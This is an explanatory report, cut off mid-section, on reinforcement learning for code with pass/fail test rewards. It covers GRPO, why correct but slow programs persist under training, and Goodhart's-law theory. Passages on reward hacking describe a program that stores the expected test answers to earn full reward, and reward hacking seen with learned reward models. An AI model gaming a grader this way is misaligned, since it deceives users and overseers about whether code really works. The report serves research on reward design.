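# Reinforcement learning for code with pass/fail rewards: why correct programs can stay slow, and what feedback about cost must contain

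## What a pass/fail reward measures and what it leaves out

In reinforcement learning for code, a language model writes programs, a computer runs them, and training makes programs like the successful ones more probable. Success nearly always means giving the right output on a set of tests. The time and memory a program uses when it runs count little or not at all. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, describe execution in the standard method as mostly a binary check and observe that training for correctness has not made code models write reliably fast programs.

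### The training loop

Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a complete training run that began with Qwen3-14B, an existing language model, and 24,000 contest-style programming problems. Each problem came with tests, hundreds of them on average, that pair an input with the correct output. The model wrote eight Python programs for each problem, and each program ran on the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed every test, and −1 if it gave a wrong answer on any test or needed more than 15 seconds or 4 gigabytes of memory. The training software used these rewards to adjust the model's weights, then repeated the cycle. After four days on 48 processors, the model solved 67.87 per cent of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, on a single attempt, up from 60.79 per cent.

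The model under training is the policy. For a given problem it assigns a probability to every program it might write, and sampling draws programs from that distribution. The reward is the number that the grader attaches to a program. *Ring-lite* (2025), the report on another reasoning model, gives the usual rule for code:

R = 1 if all test cases pass, and R = 0 otherwise.

A pass/fail reward, or binary correctness reward, is 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Training that uses no other signal is correctness-only training, which papers often call standard RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). It aims to maximise the average reward over all problems and sampled programs, which equals the probability that a sampled program passes its tests. Running time affects this probability only when a time limit makes a slow program fail.

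A rule must still convert rewards into changes of the weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the one now in wide use, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model of about the same size as the policy to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that second model and compares each program with the others written for the same problem. The result of the comparison is the program's advantage:

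advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that two of eight programs pass and six fail, with rewards of 1 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of programs with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest, in proportion to the size of the advantage, and a cap limits how far a single update can go. Only how a program's reward compares with the rest of its group matters, so Nous Research's rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as 1 and 0. Its run used variants of GRPO that keep this formula. DeepSeekMath sampled groups of 64 answers per question, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports groups of 16.

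### Why tests became the grader

The designer wants useful software, but training optimises a measurable proxy for it, which is whether the program passes its tests. A machine can easily check this by comparing the program's outputs with a finite list of expected ones.

DeepSeek's developers preferred this proxy to a learned reward model, a neural network that predicts how good an answer is, because a policy under heavy training can find answers that such a network overrates. This is specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means satisfying the stated objective without achieving the intended result. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommended rule-based checks, including test cases for programming problems, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, the developers left learned reward models out of DeepSeek-R1's training on reasoning tasks because they had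 seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training.

There is also evidence for keeping the reward all-or-nothing. On a hard problem every program in a group may fail, in which case all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the attempt. Partial credit for the share of tests passed could give the model something to learn from in such cases. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on three base models, with all other settings equal. Partial credit sped up early learning in the main experiment but did not reliably improve the final result. On one model, Qwen3-4B, it did worse, solving 44.2 per cent of test problems on one attempt, against 46.4 per cent with the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit can also favour slow programs more than the all-or-nothing reward does. In one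 example, a brute-force program that relied on dividing enormous integers passed 84 per cent of the tests before it ran out of time, and so could receive a larger advantage than a program with a sound method and a small bug.

### Two ways to find a duplicate

A small task shows what the strict rule leaves out. Given a list, decide whether any item occurs twice. One correct program compares every pair of items:

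```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

Another goes through the list once and keeps the items it has already met in a hash set, a structure that computes from an item's value where to store it. Checking whether an item is present then takes about the same time, on average, however many items the set holds:

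```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    seen = set()
    for item in items:
        if item in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(item)
    return False
```

The two programs return the same answer on every list. For a list of n items with no duplicates, the pairwise program makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons and the hash-set program makes n look-ups. The table shows their running times on a machine that performs ten million comparisons or look-ups a second.

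| Items in the list | Pairwise comparisons | Time | Hash-set look-ups | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.5 milliseconds | 100 | 0.01 milliseconds |
| 10,000 | about 5 × 10⁷ | 5 seconds | 10,000 | 1 millisecond |
| 1,000,000 | about 5 × 10¹¹ | about 14 hours | 1,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The important difference is how running time grows with input size. A list ten times as long takes the hash-set program ten times as long and the pairwise program a hundred times as long. Computer scientists write these growth rates as O(n) and O(n²), leaving out constant factors because the growth rate outweighs them on large enough inputs. On very short inputs, the constants can matter more. A look-up in a hash set involves more work than a plain comparison, so the pairwise program may be faster on a list of five items. The hash-set program also uses more memory to save time on long lists, because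 it must keep a record of every item, while the pairwise program needs almost no extra memory.

If the tests use only lists of a hundred items or fewer, both programs finish in under a millisecond and pass. Both therefore earn a reward of 1, which does not reflect the 14 hours.

Human programmers make the same mistake, and correct output can hide it for years. In *How I cut GTA Online loading times by 70%* (2021), a player who goes by t0st investigated why the game still took six minutes to load seven years after its release. One of two causes was a duplicate check that compared each new item in a catalogue of some 63,000 with all the earlier ones, making nearly two billion checks. Every item was unique, so the checks were unnecessary. Removing them cut the loading time to four and a half minutes, and also fixing the code that read the catalogue cut it to 1 minute 50 seconds. The 90 seconds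 saved by removing the duplicate check imply a speed of about 22 million checks a second, the same order of magnitude as the speed assumed in the table. The game's maker, Rockstar, released an official fix that March, according to PC Gamer's *Rockstar thanks GTA Online player who fixed poor load times*.

### How much a time limit reveals

Most pass/fail graders account for efficiency only through a time limit, though a few add a memory limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a minimal grader that runs the tests with a limit of three seconds and returns 0 if the time runs out. Nous Research allowed 15 seconds. Li and colleagues set the limit for each problem at three times the running time of a reference solution, a program already known to be correct, but never below 10 seconds or above 30. They wanted, in part, to avoid cutting off programs that are correct but slow.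 If the reference solution takes a tenth of a second, a correct program can take a hundred times as long and still pass.

Such a limit only separates programs that finish in time from those that don't. On the machine in the table, the pairwise program can make 150 million comparisons within the 15-second limit, enough for a list of about 17,000 items. The hash-set program needs less than two milliseconds for the same list. Both programs receive the same reward, although the hash-set program is more than 8,000 times as fast.

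A program that exceeds its time or memory limit may be correct or wrong. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) reran such programs with a hundred times as much time, and between 16 and 40 per cent then passed every test. Others, on closer review, contained errors that the time-out had hidden. A pass/fail reward gives 0 to a slow correct program, a slow wrong one and a fast wrong one.

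A time limit rejects more slow programs when the test inputs are larger. With a list of a million items, the pairwise program would exceed any of these limits. DeepSeek-R1's developers prompted a model to write test generators for contest problems, asking for inputs large enough to test "time complexity", the rate at which running time grows with input size. Many test collections let much slower programs pass. In the contest problems that Chambon and colleagues selected for training, the original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so programs dozens of times slower than usual could pass even with a three-second limit.

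### An omitted quality and an exploited grader

A third program for the duplicates task contains a copy of every list in the tests along with the expected answer, and returns "no duplicates" for any other list. It passes every test and earns 1, as the pairwise and hash-set programs do. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, DeepCoder's developers designed their reward to prevent tricks like this, where a model prints memorised answers to public tests.

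The memorising program and the pairwise program both fall short of what a user wants, but for different reasons. The memorising program does not do the task. It earns its reward through a fault in the grader, which uses the same few lists every time, and it would fail on a new list containing a duplicate. The pairwise program answers correctly for any list, given enough time, so testing it on more short lists would never distinguish it from the hash-set program. Its defect is that it is slow, which the reward does not measure.

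The two problems need different remedies. To stop programs from exploiting the grader, the designer needs tests that can't be predicted and a sandbox that the programs can't tamper with. A quality that the reward omits has to be measured separately, because even a perfect correctness check would give both correct programs a 1.

The literature uses the term "reward hacking" more loosely than this. Zheng and colleagues treat correct but slow code as a controlled form of reward hacking, in which a program passes small tests but violates an efficiency requirement on larger inputs. The label suits contest problems because their statements normally set a maximum input size and a time limit, so a program too slow for the largest inputs fails part of the stated task. It suits the duplicates task less well, because that task as worded above sets no limit and the pairwise program meets every stated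 requirement.

Correct but slow code matters partly because whoever runs it pays for processor time on every run, and code that is slow enough is useless at any price. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *RLPF* that performance-critical code may pass all its tests and still be unusable if it is much slower than a simple baseline, yet most training signals for code measure only correctness.

Program speed is also useful to study scientifically because it is unusually easy to measure. Many objectives leave out something their designers care about, and the missing quality is often hard to measure, so it is hard to tell how much training has neglected it. With speed, researchers can time the programs that earned full reward and compare them with faster programs for the same problem, without first deciding whether the model cheated.

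## How training treats two correct programs of different speed

Two correct programs earn the same reward, so correctness-only training never favours one of them for being faster. The mix of fast and slow programs can still change during training for reasons unrelated to speed. Simple mathematical models show when the mix stays the same, when the more common kind of program displaces the rarer one, and why slow methods are often more common at the start. The general formulas come from published papers, but this report derives their application to fast and slow programs. The example figures are illustrations, not measurements.

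### One group of eight programs

Suppose the model writes eight programs for a problem. Two are correct and fast, three are correct and slow, and three are wrong. The average reward is 5/8 = 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. GRPO then assigns these advantages:

| Programs | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | 2 | 1 | +0.77 | +1.55 |
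| Correct and slow | 3 | 1 | +0.77 | +2.32 |
| Wrong | 3 | 0 | −1.29 | −3.87 |

Every correct program receives the same advantage, whether it runs for a millisecond or ten seconds. More of the correct programs are slow than fast, so the slow ones receive 60 per cent of the total positive advantage.

Other formulas for the advantage also treat the fast and slow correct programs equally, as long as they use only the rewards. Li and colleagues also trained models with a method called leave-one-out, which subtracts the average reward of the other seven programs from each program's reward. Here it would give each correct program +0.43 and each wrong one −0.71. For timing rewards, Chambon and colleagues subtracted the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, which here would give +0.375 and −0.625.

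If all eight programs pass, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the group has no effect on the weights, even if one program is thousands of times faster than another. Zheng and colleagues skip such groups in training. Yet these groups would be the best for learning about speed, because every program in them is correct and only speed is left to compare. They also become more common as the model improves.

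### With a penalty for leaving the starting model

Advantages determine a single update. To find out where many updates lead, it helps to look at the quantity that training maximises. In its original form, GRPO maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over programs y drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy under this objective is

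π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a standard result, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. The objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes only when π = π*.

The effect on a fast correct program f and a slow correct program s follows in two lines:

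π*(f)/π*(s) = π_ref(f)/π_ref(s) × exp((r(f) − r(s))/β)

r(f) = r(s) = 1, so the exponential equals 1 and π*(f)/π*(s) = π_ref(f)/π_ref(s).

The ratio of fast to slow programs therefore stays the same as in the starting model for any β above zero. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives the general result that the best policy keeps the starting model's proportions among all answers with equal rewards.

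A model might write a slow correct program 30 per cent of the time, a fast correct one 10 per cent and a wrong one 60 per cent. With β = 0.5, the best policy writes 62 per cent slow correct programs, 21 per cent fast correct ones and 17 per cent wrong ones. As β approaches zero, these figures approach 75, 25 and 0 per cent. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model. Sampling from the starting model and discarding every program that fails would give the same distribution.

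The share of all programs that are both correct and fast has risen from 10 to 25 per cent, although the reward did not depend on speed. Fast programs still make up one in four of the correct ones, so the model is no more likely than before to make a correct program fast. An experimenter who counts only fast correct programs could mistake the rise for a gain in efficiency.

A small difference in reward would change the ratio of the fast program to the slow one. With β = 0.1, raising the fast program's reward from 1 to 1.11 multiplies this ratio by exp(1.1), or about three, which makes the two equally common.

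### Without the penalty

Many current training recipes drop the penalty. Li and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both trained without it, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets β to zero, following other recent work. The objective then has no single best policy because, as Dymetman points out, every policy that writes only correct answers gets the maximum score. A model that always finds duplicates by comparing every pair scores 1, as does one that always uses a hash set, so the path that training takes determines which policy results.

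The simplest model of that path gives each program its own adjustable number, called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, the logit of program y moves at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

The factor π(y) is there because the model samples a common program more often and so reinforces it more often. With the same starting mix as before, the average reward is 0.4 and the rates are:

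- slow and correct: 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.18
- fast and correct: 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.06
- wrong: 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24

The slow program's logit rises three times as much as the fast program's. After one update with a step size of 1, the slow program's share grows from 30 to 38 per cent and the fast program's from 10 to 11 per cent. The ratio between the two shares rises from 3 to about 3.4.

The later course of training can be calculated exactly for very small steps. The three rates add up to zero, so the sum of the logits is constant. The difference between exp(−z) for the fast program and exp(−z) for the slow one, where z is the logit, also stays constant. These two facts fix the mix at every level of correctness:

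| Correct programs | Slow, with penalty | Fast, with penalty | Slow, no penalty | Fast, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 90% | 67.5% | 22.5% | 80% | 10% |
| 99% | 74% | 25% | 95% | 4% |

Without the penalty, the fast program's share rises to about 12 per cent and then falls. With unlimited training it would disappear, even though it never fails a test. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which multiplies all three rates by the same number. This changes the speed of training on this problem, but the programs' shares still pass through the same combinations.

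Several papers from 2026 derive this rich-get-richer effect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proves it for any two outcomes of a softmax policy. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives it for GRPO and tests it on a small softmax policy with three correct outputs. In the test, probability concentrated on the correct output that was most likely at the start. When all outputs started equally likely, it concentrated on whichever correct output happened to be sampled more often. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result for graders that make mistakes. If the grader does better than chance, wrong answers disappear and probability concentrates on the correct answer that was most likely at the start.

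Correctness-only training widens the initial lead of whichever correct program is more common, whether it is fast or slow. If the starting model wrote the fast program 30 per cent of the time and the slow one 10 per cent, the fast program would go from three times as common to eight times as common by the time 90 per cent of programs were correct.

Sinha and colleagues say the collapse does not depend on the optimisation algorithm, which is too strong. Rad and colleagues also discuss the replicator equation, a model from evolutionary biology in which each probability grows in proportion to its current size and to its advantage over the average. Under that equation, two equally rewarded programs grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays the same. The widening gap therefore comes from the way updates act on logits as well as from the reward. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening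 and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that a correct answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. This finding is compatible with an unchanged ratio, since the gains are also proportional when 30 per cent becomes 75 and 10 becomes 25.

### Slow methods are often easier to get right

The models described so far leave out how a program is written. A language model picks a method and may then make a mistake in carrying it out. Brute force, which tries every possibility, is often simple to write, while a faster method may need an insight and careful handling of special cases.

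Suppose the model tries brute force and a clever method equally often. Brute force succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the clever method 50 per cent, so the average reward is 0.65. In a large group, a correct program has an advantage of +0.73 and a wrong one −1.36, whichever method it uses. The average advantage is +0.31 for brute-force attempts and −0.31 for clever ones. Training moves the model away from the clever method because that method fails more often.

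With the penalty, the best policy uses the two methods in the ratio

brute force : clever = (0.8 × exp(1/β) + 0.2) : (0.5 × exp(1/β) + 0.5)

The ratio is 1.28 to 1 at β = 1 and 1.46 to 1 at β = 0.5, and it approaches 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 to 1, as β approaches zero. It can't go higher, because the best policy removes the failed programs and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions.

The limit of 1.6 assumes that the model can learn to avoid each faulty program separately. If it can only choose between methods, and their success rates are fixed, the methods have average rewards of 0.8 and 0.5 and the ratio becomes exp(0.3/β). That is 20 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 1,800 to 1 at β = 0.04. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves more generally that a large enough reward gap, relative to β, pushes nearly all probability onto one strategy. Real training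 probably falls between the two cases, since a model can learn to avoid some mistakes but not all. The model may also get better at the clever method, and if that method came to succeed more often than brute force, the preference would reverse.

The 80 and 50 per cent are invented, but some evidence supports a gap of this kind. Chambon and colleagues cite results for the model Qwen3-32B on BigO(Bench), a benchmark that tests how a program's resource use grows with its input. The model's success rate was 70.0 per cent for correctness alone and 43.5 per cent when the program also had to have the best growth rate. These figures don't show how often the model tried an efficient method and failed, rather than never trying one. The gap also depends on the task. The hash-set program for finding duplicates is about as short and simple as the pairwise one, so the argument is weak for that task.

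Adding a test with an input so large that brute force cannot finish within the time limit makes brute force fail every time, while the clever method still succeeds half the time. The average reward drops to 0.25, and the average advantages become −0.58 for brute force and +0.58 for the clever method. In the model with the penalty, the probability of choosing the clever method approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The preference reverses once the test rejects more than three-eighths of the brute-force programs that would otherwise pass, because brute force's success rate then falls below the clever method's 50 per cent.

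The larger test also makes the problem harder, cutting the share of attempts that pass from 65 per cent to 25 per cent. If the model can't get the clever method to work, every program fails and the model learns nothing from the problem. Zheng and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained models with larger tests. On hard problems, fewer programs ran out of time or memory, but more gave wrong answers.

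### Shared weights and other complications

A real language model computes the probabilities of all programs from the same weights, not from a separate logit for each program, so reinforcing one program changes the probability of others. Huang and colleagues measured this effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct solutions to mathematics problems. Reinforcing a solution tended to raise the probability of others that used the same method, but had a weak or negative effect on solutions that used a different method. This gives some support for treating slow and fast programs as two competing groups, at least where they use different methods, although the measurement was not on code.

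Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition that covers shared weights. Their subject is wrong answers that a grader accepts, but the algebra requires only two groups that both earn a reward of 1, so it applies equally to slow and fast correct programs. For each group, take the direction in which a change of the weights raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Call these vectors S for slow, F for fast and W for wrong programs, and let q be the slow share of correct programs. Under idealised continuous training, q rises exactly when

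(S − F) · (F − W) + q × |S − F|² > 0

The term with q is never negative and grows with the slow share, which is the rich-get-richer effect. The other term can have either sign. It is negative when changes that raise the probability of fast programs relative to wrong ones also raise it relative to slow ones. If it is negative enough, fast programs gain share even though they are rarer. In the three-program softmax model, this other term equals −1 and the term with q equals 2q, so the slow program gains exactly when it makes up more than half of the correct ones. For a large network, we can't tell which programs gain without measuring these quantities.

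The length of the model's reasoning can also matter. Some versions of GRPO divide each answer's contribution to the update by its length, and Chambon and colleagues note that this gives too little credit to long, successful reasoning. If a fast program takes longer reasoning to find than a slow one, these versions would give it less credit even though the two programs have equal advantages.

A penalty may protect the original mix less well than the formula suggests. Dymetman argues that a real network can usually only approximate the filtered model. In an example with five possible outputs, one policy is 93 per cent correct and keeps the starting proportions among correct outputs. Another is 98 per cent correct but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output. When β is small enough, the concentrated policy scores higher, because its extra correctness outweighs the larger penalty.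 Huang and colleagues also saw accuracy suddenly collapse late in training under five recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty, and attribute this to the loss of distinct strategies.

The penalty's effect also depends on which policy it measures distance from. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps a penalty with β = 0.04 in its GRPO baseline because removing it made training collapse when rewards were rare. Since the experiments train from scratch and have no separate starting model, this penalty limits the distance from the policy that generated the latest batch of answers. It slows each change but does not pull the mix back to its original proportions.

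### What the starting model can already write

Training can only reinforce programs that the model samples. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, an answer that starts with zero probability stays there. Lochab and colleagues add that an answer with a probability well below 1/K hardly ever appears in a group of K samples, and they call its loss irreversible. A rough calculation supports a slightly weaker claim. A fast program with a probability of 0.1 per cent has a 1.6 per cent chance of appearing in a group of 16. If its probability stays the same, it has a 38 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 30 passes through the training problems, about as many as in Chambon and colleagues' main runs. When it does appear, it gets no more credit than a slow correct program.

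How far this limits a model depends on whether training with verifiable rewards teaches new abilities or mainly makes the starting model's existing good answers more frequent. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which standard training often raised pass@1 but left pass@k unchanged or lower at large k. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-14B. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, but with 64 attempts the starting model solved more problems than the trained one. That test used one model and 30 problems, so it is weak evidence for the book's broad conclusion that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do.

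Other work from 2026 disagrees or gives mixed evidence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks can build chains of reasoning that the starting model lacked, and the curriculum paper argues that a suitable sequence of problems can extend what a model can solve. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compared training on task rewards with sharpening alone. It found that sharpening the model's output at the time of use could compete with reward training, but that using reinforcement learning to sharpen the model was highly unstable. In October, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as debated.

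Which programs training can reinforce depends on whether it mostly sharpens the starting model's existing preferences or creates new methods. If it mostly sharpens, a fast method that the starting model rarely uses will probably remain rare. This would fit Chambon and colleagues' finding that correctness-only training leaves many correct programs slow. If training creates new methods, a pass/fail reward still selects among them by how often they pass.

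## What Goodhart's law and related theory say about the omitted cost

Researchers usually discuss the gap between a reward and its purpose under the name Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this wording to a 1996 reformulation by Keith Hoskin, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997.

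Neither wording of Goodhart's law fits slow but correct code well. Unless programs exploit the tests, training does not make passing a worse sign of correctness, and passing small tests was already a poor sign of speed before training began. Later theory is more useful because it gives conditions for when an omitted quality stays the same and when it gets worse.

### Four variants of the law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say that a Goodhart effect occurs when the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapses under optimisation, and they describe four ways this can happen. For code, the goal is a correct and fast program, and the proxy is whether it passes the tests.

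In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Choosing cases with a high proxy value also chooses cases with high noise, so the goal turns out lower than the proxy suggests. A pass/fail reward does overstate the value of a slow program, but slowness is not noise in the grader. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a closer case, the "ignored additional cause", in which the goal depends on the metric and on some other factor X:

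goal = metric + X + noise

Here X is speed. If speed is unrelated to passing, the programs that pass are as fast on average as all the programs attempted. If slow programs pass more often, the passing programs are slower on average. In the earlier example, brute force succeeded 80 per cent of the time and a clever method 50 per cent. Half of all attempts used brute force, but 62 per cent of the passing programs did.

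Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to unusual values, where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A pass/fail reward has no unusual values to reach, since its maximum is 1 and ordinary programs reach it before training. Something similar happens with input size, because the two duplicate-finding programs are equally acceptable on a hundred items but differ by 14 hours on a million. However, the longer list comes from the user, so this difference between testing and use would exist without any training.

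Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. A model rewarded for length then writes longer answers that are no better. Correctness in human code may similarly be some evidence of speed, because skilled programmers tend to write programs that are both correct and fast. Training raises the pass rate by any method that works, which would weaken that evidence. Causal Goodhart applies here if the designer expected correct programs to be fast too, and its importance depends on how closely correctness and speed correlate in human code.

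Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The standard story is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. The memorising program is similar because it gets the reward by storing the expected answers instead of computing them. The pairwise program computes the answers, and its slowness doesn't increase the reward. A model can write it without having any goal opposed to the designer's.

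### An omitted quality under a shared constraint

The formal result closest to the problem of slow code concerns objectives that leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by attributes s₁ to s_L, where each attribute i has a lowest possible value, b_i. A person's utility, U(s), increases with every attribute. Only states that satisfy the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and C also increases with every attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. A machine maximises a proxy that strictly increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

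Their Theorem 1 states that if the optimisation settles at a state s*, then s*_k = b_k for every omitted attribute k. In other words, everything that the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that an omitted attribute k ends above its minimum.
2. Lowering it by a small amount ε reduces C, which makes room to raise some attribute j in the proxy by a small amount δ.
3. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value, so the optimisation would not have settled at s*.

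Maximising correctness alone can force speed down when the two share a constraint. Suppose correctness c and speed v are both at least 0, with c² + v² ≤ 100 and utility c + v. Utility is highest, at about 14.1, when c and v are both about 7.1. An optimiser that maximises only c ends at c = 10 and v = 0, for a utility of 10. If c and v instead have separate limits of 10, the optimiser still raises c to 10, but doing so doesn't require lowering v.

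Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome in Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal". Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which utility eventually becomes arbitrarily low. Roughly, moving too far in any direction must make the world impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Even then, the proxy can help at first. In their content recommender example, the reward counts advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and community well-being, and total utility rises for a while before it falls.

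### Whether the premises hold for code

A pass/fail reward is not strictly increasing, because it cannot exceed 1. The average over many problems can keep rising while some remain unsolved, but a problem on which every program passes provides no further training signal. This can happen early. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which computes rewards from executable policy rules, outcome-only rewards stopped distinguishing between answers within a few steps.

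Speed and correctness do not always compete for a shared resource. In the duplicates task, giving up speed does not make a program more correct. On harder problems the two do compete, and researchers have measured such a trade-off near the limit of a model's ability.

The time limit sets a minimum speed on the test inputs, but not on larger ones. A program that already passes gains nothing by slowing down, so a pass/fail reward gives no reason to expect programs to use all the time allowed, as Theorem 1 would predict if taken literally.

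Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later make an assumption that suits code better, that the optimiser is "efficient" and lowers an omitted attribute only where this helps the proxy. Such an optimiser would give up speed only where slower methods pass more often. Training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model comes close to this, because it changes the mix of programs only as far as the reward justifies. Without the penalty, however, the rich-get-richer effect can remove fast programs with no gain in reward.

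The mix of fast and slow programs is therefore likely to stay roughly the same when fast and slow methods pass about equally often and a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Programs are likely to get slower when slow methods pass more often, or when slow programs are more common at the start and training has no such penalty. Speed can also improve by the same mechanisms, if the tests reject slow programs or if fast ones are more common at the start.

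### When further training stops helping

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy. They call Goodhart's law weak when increasing M further is useless for G, and strong when it is harmful. Which version holds depends on how often ξ takes very large values. In one of their cases, G lies between 0 and 1 and larger discrepancies are exponentially rarer. The expected goal then rises and levels off while the measure keeps increasing. If very large discrepancies are common enough, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases.

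El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and add a benign outcome, in which the measure gradually stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum.

These results concern measures that can keep growing, so they do not apply directly to a reward of 0 or 1, but the distinction between useless and harmful optimisation is still helpful. Suppose that a fast correct program is worth 1 to the user, a slow correct one 0.2 and a wrong one 0. The table applies these values to the earlier example, in which 30 per cent of the starting model's programs are correct but slow and 10 per cent are correct and fast.

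| Correct programs | Average value, with penalty | Average value, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Approaching 100% | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With the penalty, the average value levels off at 0.40, far below the possible 1. Without it, the value peaks when about 90 per cent of programs are correct and then falls while the pass rate continues to rise, so the late stage of training is harmful in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sense. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect strong only if it drives the goal to its minimum. The example shows a weak effect by that definition, because the value never returns to 0. The size of the fall also depends on how much a slow program is worth. If it were worth 0.5 instead of 0.2, the average value would fall only from about 0.52 to 0.50.

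In both columns the model ends up more useful than it began, even though the reward ignores speed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves more generally that, however little information a proxy is allowed to carry about the true reward, some proxy can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. It also proves that a sufficiently capable agent with such a proxy would cause a catastrophe, but that result concerns agents acting in the world and has little bearing on slow programs.

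### Paying for one task out of two

Economists studied a similar problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication and concentrate on the basic skills tested.

In the model, a worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which the employer can't. The employer chooses α, the pay per unit of measured performance. If the worker does some of both tasks and the measurement of task 1 is exact, the best rate is

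α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the effort the worker takes away from task 2 for each extra unit spent on task 1. The best rate, α, is the value gained on the measured task minus the value lost on the other. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and each extra unit on task 1 takes half a unit away from task 2, α is 0.5. If the tasks are complements, so that work on one makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the employer should pay more than B₁. With the same B₁ and B₂, a ratio of −0.5 gives α = 1.5.

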